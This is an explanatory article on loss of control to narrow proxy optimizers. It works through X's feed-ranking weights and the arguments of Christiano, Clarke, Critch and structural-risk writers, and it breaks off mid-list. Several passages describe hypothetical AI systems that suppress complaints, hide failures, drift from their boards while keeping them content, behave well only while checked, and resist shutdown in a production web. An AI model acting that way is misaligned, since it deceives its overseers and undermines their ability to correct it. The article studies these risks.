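# Loss of control to narrow proxy optimizers without a general agent

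## What a narrow proxy optimizer is, and how a recommender system works

A narrow proxy optimizer is a system that works in one domain to raise one measurable number, such as clicks, watch time, profit or a performance metric. Such systems are common and mostly unremarkable, but some writers on AI risk argue that many of them together could move a society away from what its members want, until people can no longer change its direction, even though none of the systems has general intelligence or a plan. Others reply that companies and institutions remain in charge of all these systems, or that the harm is real but has little in common with an AI takeover.

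The central case is the recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. It suits the question because it clearly optimizes a metric and has no intentions toward anyone. X (formerly Twitter) has also published much of its ranking code, so the argument can start from a real system.

### Four terms

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, an editor who wants to know whether an article did its readers any good might count clicks. On social media the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. "Engagement is easy to measure, so the platforms use it as the primary metric", says Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X users, in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).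 A proxy can be useful, since people often click on things they are glad to have read. But a measure tends to become less reliable when people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

A narrow proxy optimizer is a system that selects outputs in one domain to raise one proxy and has no aims or plans outside that domain. A program that sorts a list by a predicted score qualifies, and calling it an optimizer doesn't imply that it wants anything. A modern feed ranker predicts many quantities, but it must put posts into a single order, so it combines these predictions into one score, which is the proxy.

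Unlike a feed ranker, which can only choose the order of posts, a general agent is a system that can pursue goals across many domains by making and revising plans. Humans are the familiar example. Someone who wants a company to grow can hire people, redesign the product, or sue a rival, and try something else if that fails.

Loss of control is a condition in which people can no longer steer a system or a society's course, whether or not anything else has taken control. A ship is out of its captain's control if mutineers hold the wheel, but also if the rudder has jammed and nobody is steering. A takeover, in which one or more AI systems acquire decisive power over humanity, is like the mutiny. Loss of control to narrow proxy optimizers would be like the jammed rudder. People must be *unable* to steer, so a society that could change course but hasn't has not yet lost control, though it may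 be hard to tell the two apart from the outside.

### A feed, step by step

Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, found that it was a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the sort that most large platforms use. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, described TikTok's algorithm as similar, based on a December 2021 report that it predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. Details differ between companies, but the outline below applies fairly well across them.

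When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts. Twitter's 2023 pipeline, as Li and Gao (2026) reconstruct it in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, collected roughly 1,500 tweets at this stage. About half came from accounts the user followed. The other half came from accounts the user didn't follow, found by services that look for communities of similar users and trace links between accounts. The split varied from user to user. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, points out that someone who has a new account or follows few people runs out of tweets from followed accounts, so the system has to fill the feed from elsewhere. A small statistical model that needed little compute then cut the pool down.

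Next, a larger neural network, which Twitter called the Heavy Ranker, took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the tweet and past behaviour. For each tweet it produced a list of probabilities, one for each thing the user might do: like it, reply, retweet it, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, or give negative feedback such as "not interested". Milli and colleagues count ten types of engagement in the April 2023 version. For a tweet only seconds old, the model had to rely on the text, the author and the author's network. According to Messing, real-time data on people's reactions came to dominate the prediction as it accumulated, so a tweet's first few minutes mattered a lot.

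The system then turns the list of probabilities into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the weight on likes, p₂ the chance of a reply and w₂ the weight on replies, and so on. Li and Gao describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task, and setting the weights as a judgement the platform makes about how much each reaction is worth. Data about users can't settle whether a reply should count for two likes or twenty-seven. Narayanan explains that in 2023 Twitter kept the weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them so often.

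The system then sorts items by score, highest first. The company also applies its own rules. A 2023 Twitter engineering post, which *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* quotes, lists filters that remove tweets from blocked users and tweets the user has already seen. Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the audience, since a higher score changes what people see, which changes what they do, which changes later scores.

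In that loop, the last part of the process, the system logs what each user did with each post it showed, and engineers use the logs to train the next version of the prediction model. This retraining is how the ranker keeps up with new topics and changing tastes. But Ashton and Franklin (2022) observe in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that if predictions improve over time, it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

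### Two posts and a sum

The weights deserve a worked example, because they do more than one might expect. In the table that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. Li and Gao give these values, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the same three along with 12.0 for a certain kind of profile click. (Other figures are in circulation. Messing, writing within days of the release, put a reply at 27 retweets. Twitter revised the file soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference.)

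This example has one user and two posts, and it ignores every reaction except likes and replies. Post A is a pleasant photograph, which the user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Post B is an opinion about parking, which has a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply.

- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56

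B scores about three times as high as A. Among a thousand users with the same probabilities, A would collect 100 likes and 10 replies, and B would collect 40 of each. B would get fewer likes and fewer total reactions, 80 against 110, but would still rank well above A in the feed. The two posts tie when a reply is worth exactly two likes, and B leads whenever a reply is worth more than that. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 likes.

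Whether it is a mistake to weight replies heavily depends on what a reply is evidence of, and the sources differ on this. Li and Gao class replies as slow, effortful responses and suppose that Twitter weighted them heavily because they reveal more about a post's quality. Stanford HAI describes replies as an especially heavily weighted signal in a system that it says treats outrage as interest. Both readings are reasonable, since some people reply to a post because it made them think and others because it made them furious. The formula counts both kinds of reply in the same term.

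### Where the goals are

So far "the system" has meant the ranker, which is the lowest of three levels at which optimization happens. A lot of confusion in this debate comes from treating the three levels as one.

During training, the model outputs a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap between that probability and the user's logged behaviour. This pushes the model towards accuracy, while the push for engagement comes from the sort, which puts the items with the highest weighted sum at the top. Neither step involves planning. The formula above has no term for the user's life next year or the state of the country, and the ranker never compares strategies for changing them. It is contested whether training on logs can still produce a system that changes its users without intending to.

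The company uses A/B tests to decide which version of the ranker to keep. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users either the current ranker or a candidate replacement, then compares the results. Twitter had a platform for this named Duck Duck Goose, which Messing says the company used, at least historically, to evaluate whether to ship a product. A/B testing is an example of an outer loop, a process in which engineers, experiments or markets repeatedly determine which version of a system is kept.

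The outer loop, in which a platform tests and selects ranking algorithms, can have a different proxy from the model inside it. The model predicts likes and replies on a single post. Milli and colleagues note that platforms run A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that best retain users. Retention shows up over weeks, so a test can favour a version because of slow effects that are not in the model's training target, and the engineers who keep that version may not know why it won. This is the best reason not to dismiss the whole worry on the grounds that a ranker only predicts the next click.

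The outer loop is also where people decide which versions to try, which metrics to compare and whether to overrule the result. In the 2023 release, Messing found that Twitter had built a suite of metrics about Elon Musk's experience of the site and fed them to the experimentation platform, alongside similar metrics for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Employees, rather than the ranker, chose these metrics, evidently because they had concluded that a change was bad if it hurt the owner's feed.

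The third level is competition, in which the market selects among companies somewhat as an A/B test selects among rankers. According to Messing, engaging posts keep people logged in, and people who stay logged in see more advertisements and supply more data for targeting them. Suppose one company re-weights its feed towards what users say they value, and its users spend 5% less time there. If advertisers shift their spending to wherever users spend their time, some of the company's revenue goes to rivals that didn't make the change. If this happens often enough, engagement-heavy feeds become the norm, even though no one chose them for the industry as a whole.

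The market is only somewhat like an optimization algorithm, though, and is better understood as a pressure on companies than as a third algorithm. An A/B test can cleanly compare huge randomized groups, whereas the social media market has only a handful of companies, whose success also depends on lawsuits, fashion, and which platforms people's friends use. Li and Gao observe that platforms may build vastly different recommendation models for different business objectives, which fits poorly with the idea that competition forces them all to use the same formula.

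Goals and plans exist at the middle level, in the people who run the company. The ranker has none, and the market has none of its own, although everyone in it is planning. Engineers and executives are general agents by the definition above, and a company that coordinates them arguably is one as well. "Without a general agent" can therefore only mean that no *artificial* general agent is involved, and that the human ones, who each plan for a product or a firm, do not together steer the whole system.

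### Rankers in 2026

X has since replaced most of the 2023 system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X published a second, rebuilt system in January 2026 and claimed to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, now replaces the Heavy Ranker. X describes it as an adaptation of Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released earlier. A language model predicts the next word in a sequence. The new ranker uses a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how that user will react to a candidate post.

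The ranker described in X's code shares an architecture with a chatbot, but it still outputs a list of probabilities, and X still computes the final score as a weighted combination of them. X also uses Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, and it has withheld those systems so that spammers cannot study them, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records a statement by Musk about replacing the recommendation algorithm with a "lightweight version of Grok". If a general-purpose model composed the feed from instructions, the feed would fit the definition of a narrow proxy optimizer less well than it does now.

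The largest release came on 13 August 2026, with the weights in actual use and the code that trains the production model. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the Russian title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main values:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
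| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The two earlier posts now score closer together. A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, a little over twice as much. The lower reply weight also makes it easier for likes to make up for a lack of replies. To match B with likes alone, a post would need a 44% chance of a like, whereas under the 2023 weights it would have needed 112%, which is impossible.

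The negative weights are so large that users soon concluded one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, and Antipov relays their explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If that ratio held for post B, its chance of a report would be below 0.004% and would lower its score by less than 0.01 points. But if the predicted chance were one in a thousand, B would lose 0.234 points, which outweighs everything else in the sum. Its score would fall just below zero, and the photograph would rank above it.

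X also deliberately adjusts its own scores. Repeated posts by one author count for progressively less, down to a quarter of their original score. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep three-quarters of their score. A later step moves similar posts apart, and some posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers are lifted towards roughly fifteenth place in the feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, counts about sixty separate predictions and reports a bonus of 15 to the reply weight when viewer and author follow each other. The ranker does maximize a number, but X built that number from many compromises rather than clicks alone, and its adjustments keep the number from being fully maximized.

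X says publicly that its feed selects posts by interest, using signals such as what the system "thinks users may be interested in", in Kumari's summary. In the code, interest means the probabilities in the table and others like them. Some of the company's preferences have also become harder to see. The older code had visible labels for Musk's posts and for the two American parties. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that such leanings are now inside the trained model, which was trained on past likes, replies and reposts to treat whatever drew attention as probably interesting. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker and the scorer themselves. Researchers can therefore see how a given post would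 score, but they learn much less about why a reply was worth 13.5 in 2023 and 5 in 2026. The ranker cannot change that number, so someone at the company changed it, either on their own judgement or because of a test result.

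## The view that society can lose control with nobody taking it

Whoever lowered X's reply weight could tell that the old weight wasn't having the effect the company wanted, and could change it. Some AI safety researchers think that a whole society could gradually lose both abilities as it hands more decisions to machines that optimize metrics. The best-known statements of this view are two blog posts, one about measurement and one about competition.

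### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) thinks an AI catastrophe probably won't match the familiar picture, in which a powerful and malicious system catches its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. His alternative has two parts, and Part I, "You get what you measure", involves no malicious actor.

1. Trial and error works best on goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever would move him. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't proceed this way, because no quick reading shows whether the vote helped create the society Bob wants. Christiano lists other pairs of the same sort: reported crime and actual crime, reported life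 satisfaction and a good life, a feeling of certainty and knowledge of the world, wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

2. Machine learning widens the gap, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. Institutions already lean towards what they can count, and the new technique strengthens that habit. At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have a powerful influence on where society goes. Christiano expects their reasoning to become weaker and weaker relative to what trial and error can produce.

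3. People try to harness the new power by building proxies for what they care about, and over time the proxies come apart from their purposes. Companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation seems to address real problems because it has undermined people's ability to perceive the problems. Investors who want to spend their profits on changing the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have changed it.

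4. For a while people can repair the proxies. They recognise a problem, choose a better measure and restrict the worst abuses, much as a platform re-weights its feed. But as the whole arrangement grows more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs trial and error of its own. Trial and error needs something easy to measure, so the effort to correct the proxies ends up pursuing another proxy, perhaps over a longer timescale.

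5. Eventually, large attempts at repair meet opposition from the combined optimization of millions of systems with simple goals. Suppose a reform makes it easier to complain about the police. Complaints go up, and every system whose job is to keep complaints down responds by pushing them back down.

Christiano spends little more than a sentence on opposition to repairing the proxies, although his argument depends heavily on it. If people could always repair them, the earlier steps would describe a long series of damaging mistakes rather than a loss of control.

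Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would in fact get richer for a while. Many would have a vague sense of trouble, and some would back populist reforms, most of them badly aimed. A state that tried to slow the process would fall behind economically and militarily. It would also look less prosperous, and the appearance of prosperity is one of the things the systems are optimizing. Educated opinion would be divided, since the forces at work would resemble corporate lobbying or the ordinary problem of managers who serve themselves instead of their employers. Some people would reasonably ask whether the systems' implicit purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In this outcome, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", human values end up as one of many forces in the world, and not an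 especially strong one.

Part II of the post describes a different failure, which people often confuse with this one. Training tries out vast numbers of candidate policies and keeps those that score well. Once some candidates understand the world in detail, a policy that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems fail in a cascade from which people can't recover. Part I doesn't require any system that seeks influence. Christiano admits that the border is blurred, since an automated corporation that takes the money and runs might have a broken proxy or might have stopped pursuing the proxy altogether. Still, the claim that society can lose control with nobody taking it has to rest on Part I alone, not on the cascading failures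 of Part II.

### Which steps are facts and which are forecasts

Part I is short, and it shifts from the present tense to the future with little warning. Sam Clarke spent about 70 hours on it because he found it the more confusing half of the post. His restatement, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), makes the steps fairly easy to sort.

Two of them describe the world as it is. Goals that are easy to measure are easier to pursue, and machine learning is better at those goals than at others. Clarke says the claim about machine learning holds as long as nobody has a satisfactory solution to *intent alignment*, which Christiano explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as an AI trying to do what its user wants it to do. A system that could take "make the city safer" as its actual aim would not need reported crime as a stand-in.

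The remaining steps are forecasts. People will deploy proxy-optimizing systems across law enforcement, legislation and the market. They will give these systems more and more influence, until the software that assists a police force makes the force's decisions. The proxies will diverge from the real goals, and by then people won't be able to take the influence back. Clarke also makes explicit Christiano's implicit assumption that AI is by this stage responsible for a very large share of the economy. No recommender system has anything close to that share. Evidence from social media can therefore help show whether proxies drift from their purposes, but applying it to the claim about permanence requires extrapolation.

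Clarke illustrates the drift with an example that matches Christiano's contrast between reported and actual crime. CompStat is a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. On Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first. Officers later began to under-report crime to keep the crime figures down, and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders to push the activity figures up. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. If the officers were right and police had recorded every crime at the outset, then for every 100 original crimes there were now 60, and two-thirds of those went unrecorded.

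The figures come from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the measure became a poor guide to what it was meant to track, but crime still fell by 40% by the officers' own account, and outsiders found out about the misreporting. Clarke suspects that people would be slower to catch a machine-learning system doing something similar, because such systems are hard to interpret, while most human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Clarke's post that machine-learning systems are far easier to interpret than humans. He argued that if they replace people one at a time, an institution should remain about as easy to understand as before, though a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand.

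The most important forecast is that people won't be able to reverse course. Part I doesn't describe AI systems directly causing human extinction, so Clarke reasons that it can be an existential catastrophe in itself only if society gets permanently stuck, which he calls *lock-in*. He proposes five mechanisms, three of which explain why people would delay. Firms and governments that decline to use the systems lose ground to those that use them. Those who profit from the systems also lobby to keep them, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulation was under discussion. And it is hard to tell whether anything is wrong, because every clear metric is rising and critics can point only to a sense that life isn't as good as it could be.

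A delay can end, so the other two mechanisms have to explain why the loss of control would be permanent. One is dependence. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. He expects people to study how to modify the grid and to try to discredit the research, but he doesn't expect anyone to switch the grid off. People would also lose the skills to do the work themselves. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, societies would probably save money by closing most medical and law schools, which would leave too few trained humans to take the work back.

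The other mechanism is opposition from the systems themselves. Clarke argues, as Christiano didn't, that how much a system can oppose depends on how general it is. For example, an automated police service might minimize the number of complaints received by the end of each day. A long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless would not help it, because the benefit would arrive after the deadline. But it might well offer better protection to people who don't file complaints, because that can reduce complaints before the deadline. A more general system could divide a reform movement or cut the funding of rival research, but it is doubtful that a scenario with such a system still lacks a general agent. For narrow systems, active resistance therefore looks like the weakest part of the argument, and most of the case for permanence has to rest on dependence and on competition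 between the people who use the systems.

Clarke looks to history for evidence that these mechanisms are real. He considers the colonisation of New Zealand the closest case. Each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and trade did make the Māori better off at first. Collectively, though, they sold too much land for too little, and the British later turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. The Māori lost control step by step, but the British planned to get the land, so somebody did take control. Clarke's example of early agriculture fits better because nobody planned the outcome. Farming communities outnumbered and displaced foragers, and once their populations had grown they couldn't return to foraging, even though farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years. Defenders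 of existing institutions draw other lessons from history, and Clarke himself calls his precedents "far from decisive evidence".

Clarke is also unsure how bad the locked-in world would be. In the worst outcome he considers, humans become much less powerful than the machines and slowly die out, as insects do now. In the best, people correct the proxies along the way so that they come to capture much of what people value, and life is much better than today, although humanity never fully uses the resources it might have had. He thinks Christiano had in mind a world somewhat better than the present one, in which humans keep a minor share of influence over a vast future. That would be a huge loss by some standards, but the people living in that world might not feel they had lost anything.

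### The production web

In a footnote, Clarke worries that the scenario could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but leaves the idea for another time. Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), published six months later, is largely about that possibility. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. The main story is about companies.

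The scenario begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology firms use it to build and sell "management assistants" that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even resolve some conflicts. Companies that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the tools, which replace the chief executive at some companies.

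The most automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything. They form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

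For a time, consumers benefit greatly from plentiful goods at very low prices. Each company loosely aims to maximize production in its sector, but its actual objectives are encoded in a large, opaque set of parameters that were tuned for good business results during the early boom. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts offer little help because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and the goods are cheap and plentiful.

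Eventually people collectively realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their facilities are everywhere, well defended, and tied into the supply of basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and the machines don't, gradually run out.

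Critch then retells the story with different details, and every version ends the same way. In one version, the software automates engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or become less important. In a fast version, automated organisations trade in a new digital currency, and after about two years people can no longer stop the process.

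The repetition illustrates the idea in his title. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because a walker who gets distracted and wanders off will try to catch up while the others carry on. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path and the others follow, and people can change places without changing the destination. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which works somewhat like a thermostat. Faster producers expand and slower ones shrink, and human workers and managers are among the slower ones, so the economy keeps moving towards automation no matter who automates first.

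Critch concludes from this that fixing one system or one company won't be enough. If regulators shut down the leading firm, its competitors take over its customers. If one firm restrains its software out of concern for humanity, it falls behind and matters less. He adds that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it, because a single dissenter has to resist everyone else. He therefore wants researchers to look for ways to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level, and for ways companies and states can cooperate that all parties can verify. He considers this work complementary to making AI systems better behaved, and thinks both are arguably necessary. He also notes that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a competition among private bodies to supply better regulation of AI.

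The restaurant is an imperfect model for the production web. The walkers all want dinner, so anyone who strays comes back, whereas nobody in the production web wants the outcome it is heading towards. Only competition can keep companies on that course, and it has to stay fierce until the end. A reviewer who admired Critch's post objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company whose methods they dislike. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could answer most of this objection, but the post doesn't include that work.

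### Would a firm with aligned AI act against its owners?

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments under Critch's post, asking why a company would try to maximize production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He granted that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal. But a firm with aligned AI could also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as any other, then spend its earnings on whatever its shareholders wanted. Competition alone doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned AI would work to secure them for its owners. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would presumably warn the board. To Christiano, the story seemed to be about AI systems that don't do what their owners want, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

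(Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A firm can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor in which the same person holds stock.)

Critch answered with a more detailed account of how a company's board might gradually lose control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly. These meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants, but they are slow. The board sees competitors moving faster and tells the AI to check in less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Even so, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange a deal, which antitrust law might forbid anyway.

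Suppose two firms each earn 10 (the numbers are invented) while their boards review the AI's decisions. If one firm drops the reviews, it earns 12 and its slower competitor earns 6. If both drop them, each earns 8. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever the other does, but both earn less than if they had both kept them.

| | Firm B keeps reviews | Firm B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
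| Firm A keeps reviews | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| Firm A drops reviews | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns more by dropping its reviews whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop their reviews. They end up poorer than they began and know less about what their companies are doing, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone.

Christiano wasn't persuaded by this defense of the story. He said that an AI that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned", and so is one that behaves well only while somebody is checking. In the table, two boards that earn 8 instead of 10 have lost some money, but they still own their firms and can still tell the AI to stop. That situation can lead to a world without oxygen only if the AI systems at some point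 stop obeying. He agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but he denied that bad bargaining alone would leave the owners with nothing.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1. He points out that multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), while doing the same with 1 still gives 1. The 0.9999 example fits the case only if small faults compound and nobody corrects them along the way, which was part of what he and Christiano were arguing about. Christiano accepted that alignment could be discussed in degrees, but replied that the systems in the story fall far short because they could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't do it.

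They also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage human values are in a competitive economy. Critch expected entities that care only about acquiring resources to outcompete those that also care about things like good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average participant reinvests 99% of its income and one person reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by a little under a third, which helps his case. Either way, the person ends up thousands of times richer than at the start.

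Critch accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, and said he was concerned about the early period. If a subculture within one country builds fully automated companies and pulls ahead, other countries may find that the easiest way to keep up is to invest in those companies or copy them. Each step might be too small to alarm a regulator, and people who still held other values would be funding the growth of organisations that didn't share them. Christiano asked why the growth-minded companies would pull ahead, when a firm that cares about its owners can reinvest almost as much. He could see why an advantage might spread once gained, but he didn't think Critch had shown where it came from. Christiano's argument seems stronger here, unless aligned AI turns out to be slower or more expensive than the alternative. Competition would then push firms towards misaligned systems,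 which would give both men reason to worry.

Near the end of the thread, Critch restated his claim in terms of alignment. He said the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep operating. The failure depends on people setting the bar for alignment too low, and he supposed that he and Christiano might have different expectations of where people would set it. Christiano did not expect a high bar, writing that for many purposes people will be reasonably happy with systems that keep the board content and perform well in the best audits humans can follow. Commercial incentives may therefore not be enough to make the systems safe.

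## The view that this is a different kind of risk from takeover

Christiano objected that somewhere in the production web story, an AI must have stopped serving its owners. Other writers think that looking for a disobedient machine or a malicious person can miss the main cause of a disaster. They argue that a society can be seriously harmed even when every system does roughly what its makers intended, so better-behaved AI wouldn't be enough to prevent it. They don't all have the same danger in mind, and some assume AI far more capable than a feed ranker.

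### Why "who did it?" can be the wrong question

In the late 2010s, people who discussed AI risk usually sorted it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use of AI, such as making a deepfake to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives change the technology. A structural risk arises from incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

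People who hold this view cite the railways of 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking train schedules forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war.

To tell a structural risk from the others, one can imagine changing a single actor. If a terrorist loses access to a weapon, or an engineer becomes more careful, the chance of harm may fall a great deal. In a structural case it stays about the same, because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. (Critch's agent-agnostic processes are a stronger version of the same idea.)

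Pressures of this kind can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

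Some people at Uber still seem to be at fault, because they turned off the brake and the victim might well have lived if they had left it on. The structural account explains why such a decision was likely, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer it as an addition to the other two accounts. Rohin Shah raised a related worry in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, Shah noted, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Most real disasters involve some mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives, so a company that calls its problem structural may be partly right and still deserve a lot of blame.

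The same test applies to feeds. If a platform re-weights its feed towards what users say they value and those users move to its rivals, people as a whole see about as much engagement-ranked material as before, and the risk is structural. But if the users stay, perhaps because all their friends are there, the owner's decision alone reduces the harm, and the harm can be attributed to the owner. Whether the harms of recommender systems are structural therefore depends on how readily users and advertisers move, which researchers can measure.

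If a risk really is structural, the remedy has to change many actors' behaviour at once. Legislatures and courts can do this within a country through regulation and liability rules that apply to every competitor. No such authority exists between countries, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rival states have sometimes coordinated by treaty, as with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

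### A society that becomes easier to break

The structural perspective covers outcomes as different as lost privacy and nuclear war, so it doesn't explain how harms without a culprit could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes one way this could happen. She distinguishes two types of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover its potential to thrive. A *decisive* risk would come about through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. An *accumulative* risk would build through many smaller disruptions that gradually weakened society until some triggering event caused a collapse it couldn't recover from.

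Kasirzadeh borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place and spreads along the links between the economy, politics and the military. It grows as it meets other disturbances or feeds back on itself. Each time this happens, the system becomes less able to correct itself, until at some threshold a small disturbance has a very large effect.

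Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its ingredients:

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalized propaganda pollute public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible.
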